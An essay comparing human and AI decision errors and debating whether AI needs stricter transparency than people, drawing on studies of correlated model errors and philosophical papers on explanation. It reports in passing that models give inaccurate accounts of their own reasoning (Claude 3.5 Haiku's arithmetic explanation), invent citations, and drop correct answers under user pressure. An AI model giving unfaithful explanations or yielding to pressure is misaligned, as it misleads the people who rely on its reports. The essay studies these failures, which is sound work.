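A model that can do a hard task may fail at an easier one, which is less common in people. Someone who can follow a page of formal logic can nearly always tell whether a word is a palindrome. In *SyntaxBench*, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 out of 1 on simple letter tasks after seeing one example, and lower with thinking turned on. OpenAI built o1-preview for hard problems in maths and science, but it got 57.7% of Liu and colleagues' letter strings right, not much better than a coin toss. The older GPT-4o got 94% of the same strings right without written steps.

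Models also still invent sources, years after the lawyers in the Avianca case cited nonexistent judgments. In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government, produced with the help of a language model, that cited nonexistent academic works. In January 2026, GPTZero, which sells AI-text detection software, said it had found about 100 invented citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. People get references wrong too, but usually by misremembering a date or a page number. A model can supply a sensible title, real researchers' names and a likely year for a paper that doesn't exist, so readers can't tell from the reference alone that it is invented.

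### Keeping an answer and giving it up

Models can stick too firmly to an answer, and then abandon it too easily when somebody disagrees. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied both tendencies in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. They then asked again, either showing or hiding its first answer. They also gave it made-up advice, which they attributed to another model with a stated accuracy rate.

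Overall, the model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the advice contradicted its answer, the rates were 85% and 39.2%. The model wasn't just copying the answer it saw, because in a separate test with very easy questions, it changed its answer 74.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced it with a wrong one. People also tend to favour a choice they know they have made, and the participants in Trouche's experiment were much harder on their own arguments when they thought they were someone else's.

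To see whether the model gave too much weight to advice, the researchers compared its confidence with what probability theory prescribes. Suppose the model is 75% confident in answer B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says A. Its confidence in B should become

(0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56

The model should therefore be less sure but still answer B. When its first answer was hidden and the advice disagreed with it, the model's confidence fell on average about 2.6 times as far as it should have. In this example, that would take its confidence in B from 75% to about 27%, and the model would switch to A. Advice that agreed with the model changed its confidence by almost exactly the right amount.

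Here, though, the model seems to differ from people. Psychologists have long known that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, whereas this model gave too much weight to evidence against its own answer. GPT-4o behaved similarly. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to visible answers, but the researchers couldn't measure its confidence. Newer models may behave differently, but a model that changes its answer when asked to reconsider may be reacting to the presence of an objection, whether or not the objection is good.

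### When errors coincide

Independent errors tend to cancel out, which is one advantage of noise over a shared bias. Suppose three judges each decide 10% of cases wrongly, independently of one another. The majority is wrong only when at least two err on the same case, which happens 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time. If the three always err on the same cases, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the second and third judges add nothing. Errors are correlated when different reasoners make them on the same cases more often than expected by chance.

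People's errors can be correlated as well. Averaging several underwriters' quotes would remove much of the noise, but a majority vote would not reduce belief bias. If 92% of people accept the invalid argument about cigarettes, a majority of a random group of three will accept it about 98% of the time.

Simply counting how often two reasoners agree is a poor way to detect this problem, because two accurate reasoners will agree most of the time just by being right. Error consistency, or kappa, corrects for that:

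kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two judges agree here when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time, by chance they would both be right on 64% of cases and both wrong on 4%, for an expected agreement of 68%. If they actually agree on 90% of cases, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 means they err on exactly the same cases. If each judge were right 95% of the time, 90% agreement would be no better than chance.

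Kappa counts two different wrong answers as agreement, which matters when a question has several options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter measure: of the cases where at least one of two models is wrong, the share where both give the same wrong answer. The two judges with 80% accuracy are both wrong on 15% of cases, and at least one is wrong on 25%. They would score 60% if their wrong answers always matched when both were wrong, and 20% if they matched a third of the time. Their kappa would be 0.69 in both cases.

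Different models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Two related Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, did so more than 99% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so replacing the weaker models in a panel with better ones may also make the panel less diverse.

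*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. If errors were independent, a majority vote among 15 models that were each right only 75% of the time would be right on about 98% of questions.

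*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's Claude models on 46 hard science questions. All four models got six of them wrong. When GPT-4.1 and Claude gave the same wrong answer, each usually repeated it when asked again. The sample is too small to support firm conclusions, and some shared errors may come from flawed questions, where the models agree on a defensible answer that doesn't match the answer key.

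There is less evidence about whether models err on the same cases as people. In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues used kappa to study image recognition and found that neural networks made many of the same errors as each other but shared errors with people only slightly more often than chance predicts. Lampinen and colleagues found that the early language models they tested did tend to struggle with the same logic problems as people. The best models now hardly make mistakes on such problems, so that result is little evidence about the errors that remain.

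For a job applicant, correlated errors could matter more than the error rate. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all three will reject a good applicant 0.8% of the time. If they all use the same model, and it always makes the same mistakes, they will all reject a good applicant 20% of the time.

### What a fair comparison needs

A firm that wants to know whether its managers or a model make worse mistakes when screening applications should give both the same applications and the same information. If the model gets only the CV and the managers also meet the applicants, the test can't separate differences in judgement from differences in evidence. Memory counts as information too, as the experiment with flats showed.

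People and models should also get the same instructions and answer in the same form. Lampinen and colleagues made both choose exactly two cards in the Wason puzzle, because otherwise a difference in the number of cards chosen could have looked like a difference in logic. The firm should also try several wordings with the models and test several managers, since a single wording or manager may be unusual.

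It is harder to give people and models equal time. In the Wason experiment, the 15% of people who took longest, more than 80 seconds, did better than chance on realistic rules, while people overall did not. A tired manager with a minute per CV is a poor guide to how well a careful manager would do. But a model can write thousands of words in a minute, so the firm may prefer to give each side the time or money it would have in practice and report those limits.

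A report of the results should also describe the human participants. For the experiment on contradictory statements, psychologists deliberately recruited people without training in logic, whereas the models' training data included a great deal of logic. Comparing the models with logicians might have given a different result. But even mathematicians solved the abstract version of the Wason puzzle less than half the time in an earlier study.

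If some mistakes are much worse than others, a comparison of people and models should consider how serious their mistakes are as well as how many they make. If a firm's managers make ten mistakes per hundred applications and each costs the firm £500, the total is £5,000. A model that makes only two mistakes per hundred, each costing £10,000, costs the firm £20,000. The firm should also consider the harm to applicants, which won't appear in its accounts.

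Finally, the test cases shouldn't come only from one side's mistakes. Suppose the managers and the model are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. If the firm tests both on applications the managers got wrong, the managers score 0% and the model 80%. If it tests them on applications the model got wrong, the scores are reversed. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which thinking makes people worse, which was a sensible way to look for similar failures in models, but their results don't show how often thinking hurts people or models in general. Similarly, we can't estimate how often a chatbot is wrong from a collection of absurd answers, or how often people are wrong from a list of famous biases.

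## Is it a double standard to demand more transparency from AI than from people?

A rejected applicant would still want to know why a model turned her down, even if a fair test showed that it makes fewer and less serious mistakes than a firm's managers. She might also expect a fuller explanation than a manager would give. That is a double standard only if no difference between the manager and the model justifies it. Governments test lorry drivers more strictly than cyclists, and few people call this unfair, because a lorry can do more damage.

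In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan (2019) argue that regulators may be holding machines to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. They support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but disagree with many regulators about what the explanation should contain. They criticize, among others, a House of Lords committee that wrote in 2018 that nobody should use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of deep neural networks, which include language models.

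Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sums up their argument in three lines:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. The concern is therefore mistaken.

Zerilli and colleagues argue that people are no more transparent than AI, citing evidence that people misreport their own reasons and examples from the courts. A judge can state how much weight she gave each factor when sentencing someone, but not how her brain arrived at those weights. Appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable, because only the trial judge saw the witness. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that because society accepts this limited transparency from judges, it should accept the same from machines.

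Hill's summary makes the argument sound more absolute than it is in the original. Zerilli and colleagues allow a stricter standard for AI where it could become far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since strict rules might then help it reach that potential. They also want stricter standards wherever more is at stake, whether a person or a machine decides.

### Beliefs and goals instead of wiring

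Zerilli and colleagues take their view of explanation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three levels at which we can explain behaviour. Suppose a chess program moves its queen. At the physical level, we could describe the currents in the chip. At the design level, we could describe how the program scores positions. At the third level, we could say that the program wanted to save its queen and believed that a bishop was threatening it. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. It treats a system as if it had beliefs and goals, and it is justified if that helps us predict what the system will do.

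People nearly always explain each other's behavior this way. In one of the paper's examples, Mary stays in on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a home. A description of her neurons would be useless to a friend who wanted to know why she wasn't coming out. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that explanations of automated decisions should be given at the same level as Mary's reasons, and that people usually shouldn't ask for the inner workings of the software.

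The nearest equivalent for an algorithm is an account of which factors counted and how much. Reuben Binns and colleagues used examples about car insurance in a study of people's views on how just algorithmic decisions are. An insurer might tell a driver that her night-time trips raised her predicted risk of an accident, or that she would have qualified for the lowest price if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

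A driver can do more with that sentence than with a list of a million weights. It is also easier to test than most human reasons, because the insurer can enter 10% and see whether the price falls. But an explanation at the right level can still be false. A sentence about night driving would sound just as sensible if the insurer's system had really relied on her postcode.

### Why judges seem easier to understand

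*The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) tested whether people overestimate how well they understand human decision-makers. In three online experiments with about 400 people each, participants read about a judge assessing whether a prisoner would reoffend, a recruiter assessing a video interview, or a radiologist reading a scan. Half the participants instead read about an algorithm doing the same job. Everyone rated how well they understood the process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Some first had to explain the process in detail, which tends to make people notice how little they know.

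| Who decides | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm in the judge's place | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm in the recruiter's place | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm in the radiologist's place | 3.17 | 2.61 |

In all three cases, people claimed to understand the human better than the algorithm. Trying to explain the process lowered their claimed understanding more for the human than for the algorithm. The gap shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19 for the judge. For the recruiter, it shrank from 1.77 to 0.80, so almost half of it remained.

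The researchers suspected that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person does it in much the same way. To test this, they told some of another 400 participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge the risk of reoffending, and told the others that people find it very difficult. This time, participants rated their understanding before and after explaining. Those told the task was easy lowered their ratings by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. Those told it was difficult lowered them by 0.48 and 0.91, a difference that could be due to chance. Changing people's view of their own ability therefore changed their illusion of understanding the judge, but not their illusion of understanding the algorithm.

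In another experiment, some participants first wrote about what made them different from a radiologist. Their ratings fell by only 0.36 points when they tried to explain the radiologist's work, compared with 1.06 for people who hadn't done this exercise.

These results support the charge of bias, since people who find a judge less mysterious than an algorithm may be going by a feeling of familiarity. But the experiments measured only how well people thought they understood judges and algorithms, not whether they could predict what either would decide. Imagining yourself in someone's place can give the right answer, particularly when the two of you are alike.

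A biased motive can also lead to a reasonable demand. Someone who distrusts a car dealer because of his accent is prejudiced, but she is still right to have the car inspected. And if people have asked too little of judges, one remedy would be to ask more of them.

Bonezzi and colleagues warn that society may lose out if it holds algorithms to higher standards than people who are less accurate. Emma Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, an article for the British Psychological Society, replies that the claim of greater accuracy needs evidence, whether in hiring, healthcare or sentencing. She suggests that a good track record might reassure the public about an algorithm, much as a long career does about a judge.

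### Opaque in different ways

Hill is willing to grant that machines are as transparent as people, but says this doesn't make the concern about AI transparency mistaken. If you found two unlabelled bottles, one in a kitchen and one in a chemistry laboratory, you would know equally little about what was in them, but it would be sensible to ask more questions about the one from the laboratory.

Hill's most dramatic example comes from writers such as Nick Bostrom, who fear that an advanced AI might follow an instruction in a way nobody intended, even turning the universe into paper clips. Nobody knows exactly how a factory manager's brain works either, but no manager would do that. Hill doesn't claim that an AI will, only that people who take the danger seriously won't be reassured to hear that humans are opaque too.

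The argument also applies to more ordinary dangers. Courts and employers have learned to look for the forms that human prejudice takes, but an algorithm could discriminate in new ways. For example, a hiring system might mark down CVs in a file format that is common in poorer countries. No manager would think of doing this, so auditors might not think to check for it.

Hill judges decision-makers by how "stable, uniform, and safe" their hidden processes are, and argues that people's are more so than AI's. Hill applies the same standard to people, and wouldn't trust new kinds of people with our decisions if they varied as much and changed as fast as AI systems.

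Hill is right that equal opacity doesn't imply equal risk, but people are less uniform, and language models less diverse, than the contrast suggests. Two underwriters at the same company can differ by half in what they would charge the same customer, and language models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. People's mistakes do tend to be kinds that other people have seen before, which probably matters more here than whether everyone makes the same ones.

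Explanation is also not obviously the remedy for unfamiliar risks. Regulators approve some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown their effects. Trials of an AI system could provide similar assurance, but only about the situations they cover. A test with ordinary CVs wouldn't reveal the prejudice about file formats unless somebody varied the format. That is a reason to examine the system's internal workings as well, if people can interpret them.

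### When the design is the explanation

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh think a higher standard for algorithms is justified in two kinds of situation. One is when an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals would leave out what we most need to know. Their example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8 that crashed, killing all 189 people on board. An automatic system adjusted the plane's angle using a single sensor. The sensor sent a false reading, so the system pushed the nose down.

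Described at Dennett's intentional level, the system believed that the plane was climbing and decided to correct it. That description is accurate but omits what an engineer needs to know, which is that the design let one faulty sensor bring down an aircraft.

Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that we sometimes have to explain human behaviour, too, by its underlying mechanism. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, we attribute it to the disorder, not to a wish to insult anyone. But brain science can seldom explain a particular decision, whereas engineers can often find out how an algorithm works. They can also change it, which makes them more responsible for what it does than anyone is for what another person's brain does. Zerilli and colleagues agree that transparency is worth having. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that we have a default reason to make an algorithm more transparent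 than a person can be if we can do so without giving up much.

I would be wrong to treat the crash as evidence about neural networks, though, because Boeing's system followed rules that engineers had written.

Nobody can read a neural network's weights the way investigators could read those rules, so demanding to see its design may reveal much less.

In the other situation, the system is what Günther and Kasirzadeh call a proper black box, one to which we can't attribute any beliefs that make sense. They imagine a network that recognises dogs in pictures from 1,200 numbers, each standing for the colour of a pixel. The network combines these into new quantities, such as the seventh power of one number divided by the cube of another. If a quantity like that determines whether the network answers "dog", no ordinary belief corresponds to it. We could report that a bluer pixel would have changed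 the answer, but the same pixel might make no difference in the next picture. They conclude that only a design explanation is possible for such systems.

This argument is less convincing. On Dennett's account, we don't have to find a belief inside a system before attributing it. If "it takes anything with four legs and a tail for a dog" predicted the network's answers well, we could use that explanation even if the underlying arithmetic was strange. Nobody can translate a single neuron in a judge's brain into a belief either. Where no such description works, a design explanation may not help much, because knowing the number of layers and the training method won't explain why the network classified a particular picture as a dog.

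Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention in a footnote, without pursuing the point, that people have a right to privacy and machines don't. Even if a scanner could read a manager's prejudices, we might refuse to let her employer use it. A hiring program would need no such protection, though its owner may want to protect trade secrets.

### Reasons that people have to live up to

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that people are more transparent than their poor self-knowledge suggests, because others expect them to act on the reasons they give. If a manager says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience and then hires someone with just as little, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. To avoid this, she has to start treating experience as a requirement. Her explanation may have been false when she gave it, but it becomes a better guide to her decisions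 as she acts on it.

The experiments with swapped choices offer some support. In a follow-up that Peters describes, participants chose again between the same pairs of faces, and those whose photographs the researchers had swapped tended to pick the face they had defended instead of the one they had originally preferred. In a 2018 study, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate a political statement and then made it look as if they had taken the opposite view. Many didn't notice, and their attitudes shifted towards the view they hadn't held. The shift lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for that view.

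These studies show that a mistaken account of a choice can change later preferences, but they don't quite show that people then act on the particular reasons they gave. A man who said he liked a woman's dark hair might choose her again only because he remembers choosing her. A better test would be to show him new faces and see whether he now prefers dark hair.

Peters also points out that people seldom accuse each other of acting against their stated reasons, and infers that they mostly act in line with them. But colleagues rarely see enough of a manager's decisions to notice a mismatch. Suppose she rejected the applicant because of his accent but said it was because he had only one year of experience. Her stated reason then limits her prejudice only partly. If the next applicant has one year of experience and an accent she likes, she must reject him too or explain herself. But if the next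 applicant has four years and an accent she dislikes, she can find some other fault.

It also comes too late for the first applicant. Even if the manager starts following the explanation next month, it was false about the decision the applicant asked about.

Peters contrasts this with programs that explain the outputs of a separate black box. One of them, LIME, makes small changes to the inputs, records how the outputs change, and builds a simple approximation from the results. Suppose a system predicts reoffending from a prisoner's ethnicity, but age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. The explaining program might report that the system uses age. That explanation would predict many of the system's outputs correctly, but fail for prisoners whose age and ethnicity don't follow the usual pattern. A person who had cited age would be under pressure to start using it. Nothing makes the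 black box start using age, so the explanation stays wrong until a programmer notices.

A language model is different, at least within a conversation, because the same network writes the reason and the later answers, and it computes those answers from text that includes the reason. In Wu's experiment with swapped answers, DeepSeek-R1 was much less likely to accept a false account of its choice when it had written an explanation first. But many models gave up their answers under pressure from the user, so writing a reason didn't reliably keep them to an answer. Neither result shows whether a model that cites one applicant's lack of experience would apply the same rule to the next applicant in the conversation.

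A reason the model gives in one conversation normally has no effect on later ones. A new conversation begins without the text of the last one, and the model's weights haven't changed. The model may still treat the ten-thousandth applicant like the first, but it does so because its weights are the same, not because of anything it told the first. Developers can change this by saving notes for later conversations or by training the model on its own explanations. A firm could also put a rule in the model's instructions, such as a minimum of three years' experience, but then the firm, not the model, would have made the commitment, and it would still need to check that the model followed the rule.

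### What institutions add

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure objects that comparing one human mind with one neural network leaves out the institutions around the human. Courts, professional bodies and appeal panels exist partly because individuals reason badly and know themselves poorly. Maclure draws on John Rawls's idea of public reason, which holds that people who exercise power over others owe them a justification that citizens with different beliefs could accept. On this view, a judge's private thoughts matter less than whether her ruling withstands public argument.

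*Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* makes a similar point about solicitors. Clients often take a solicitor's advice without a full account of the reasons for it, but the solicitor works under professional rules and must be ready to justify it if asked.

Zerilli and colleagues doubt that institutions help as much as this suggests. They cite a research review which found that prejudicial publicity affects both judges and jurors, and they note that rights of appeal are narrow. Group discussion forces people to give reasons, but the reasons don't have to be good. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, people were more willing to let a stranger jump the queue for a photocopier if she said "because I have to make copies", which explained nothing. Zerilli and colleagues admit that a photocopier queue is very different from a public committee.

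Appeals mainly test whether a decision's stated reasons support it, so they may miss a prejudice behind a respectable argument. But some rules remove possible sources of bias, and these work even when decision-makers don't know their own motives. Judges have to withdraw from cases that involve their relatives, and many universities hide students' names from examiners. A firm can likewise remove names from CVs before a model reads them, though other details may still reveal an applicant's sex or background.

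Institutions can therefore compensate for a model's limits as well as a person's. Maclure wants the law to require organisations that automate decisions to show that they can explain and justify them, and accepts that more interpretable software is only one way to meet that requirement. A firm might give a trained employee the power to reconsider any rejection and state her own reasons. The firm would then have to justify its decisions whether a manager or a model made them.

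### Sanctions, appeals and scale

A manager who discriminates can lose her job, and a judge who takes bribes can go to prison. Nobody can punish a model this way, which might seem a reason to watch it more closely. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people need the threat of punishment only because their motives can lead them to act badly, and that a machine has no such motives.

That reply fits a simple scoring formula better than a language model, because training can reward the wrong behaviour, as it did when Anthropic trained models to follow hints to wrong answers. The people who build and sell models also have motives, such as saving money on testing. They can face fines, but a court would need evidence of what went wrong and whether they could have prevented it. A requirement to keep records and allow inspection helps supply that evidence.

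Appeals raise a similar problem. Bonezzi and colleagues describe the case of Eric Loomis, an American who received a six-year sentence based partly on an algorithm's estimate that he was likely to reoffend. He appealed because the software was proprietary and he couldn't find out how it had assessed him. The obstacle was a company's secrecy, and nothing about how people reason excuses that, since a judge can't withhold her reasoning as a supplier's property.

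The difference between AI and human decision-makers that matters most in practice is scale, meaning how many people they can affect. Zerilli and colleagues deny that scale justifies a double standard, because a supreme court's ruling can bind a whole country and a head of government can send an army to war. More is at stake when a system affects more people, and they want the strictest standard for high-stakes decisions, whether a person or an AI makes them.

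This is a sensible principle, but accepting it means granting much of what their opponents want. Supreme courts hear both sides and publish their reasons. A model that screens applicants for a thousand firms has more influence than any one manager, so it should meet a stricter standard than she does, even though they do the same job. An applicant it wrongly rejects may also face the same model at the next firm, whereas a different manager might have made a different mistake.

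Scale also makes transparency cheaper per decision. Suppose it costs £1 million to audit a model that makes five million decisions a year, and £1,000 to review the work of a manager who makes 500. The audit costs 20p per decision and the review costs £2, so a thorough check is easier to justify for the model.

### Knowing what people are like

People can often work out the reason for someone's decision even when that person doesn't give one. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* argues that our knowledge of social norms makes human decisions more intelligible than AI decisions, and that there is no obvious reason to prefer an explanation we are given to one we find ourselves. For example, if a landlord keeps turning away tenants from one ethnic group, the neighbours can suspect discrimination without his admitting it.

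But this knowledge can make people confident and wrong. In Nisbett and Bellows's experiment with the applicant for a counselling job, outsiders and readers agreed closely about what influences liking, but both groups were wrong. General ideas about human nature are most useful when they have been tested against what people do.

Peters reports that Zerilli proposed a more practical standard in 2022. Under it, an explanation should let people predict a system's outputs much better than chance, and a machine's explanations should be at least as useful for this as a human decision-maker's. At the time, Peters knew of no study comparing the two.

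Such a study could show outsiders the reasons a manager gave for 20 decisions and ask them to predict her next 100, then do the same for a model. Suppose they predict 80 of the manager's decisions correctly and 75 of the model's, while other outsiders who saw no reasons predict 78 and 55. The manager's explanations would have added 2 correct predictions and the model's 20. The manager would still be more predictable, which helps an applicant who wants to know what to expect, but that advantage would come mostly from what people already know about managers rather than from her explanations.

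### When the system explains itself in words

Most of these papers predate ChatGPT. Their typical example is a program trained to make one kind of decision, such as whether to grant a loan, and a second program that explains its results. The practical difficulty was turning a mass of numbers into something a customer could understand.

A language model removes that difficulty. When asked why it rejected an applicant, it will write a clear paragraph about her experience and the needs of the job. This is the kind of explanation that Zerilli and colleagues recommended, but a model can now produce one for any decision, whatever actually caused it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described the method taught in school, though it had computed the sum another way. A regulator who required only an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals would therefore be requiring very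 little.

*Should Care Robots Answer?* suggests that the learned structures guiding a robot's actions could be functionally equivalent to reasons, partly because they can be made accessible as explanations. With a language model, only an experiment can show whether its written explanation describes the structures that guided its output.

Peters's warning about misplaced trust has become more pressing. People accept a doctor's reasons partly because they expect her to stand by them, and they may extend the same trust to a machine that talks like a doctor but won't remember the conversation. Bonezzi and colleagues found that people project their own thinking onto a decision-maker less when they have just considered how they differ from it. A chatbot that writes in the first person may have the opposite effect and make people feel that they understand it, though this is a guess because the algorithms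 in the study didn't talk.

Zerilli and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody working on explainable AI had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people. Kleinberg and colleagues had argued something similar about detecting discrimination in 2018, and their argument applies to language models too. If a model writes that it rejected an applicant for lack of experience, the firm can test that reason by rerunning her application with altered details, which nobody can do with a manager who has already met her. Requiring this test would hold models to a higher standard than managers, but the firm can meet it easily, and the applicant would learn whether the reason she received was the real one.
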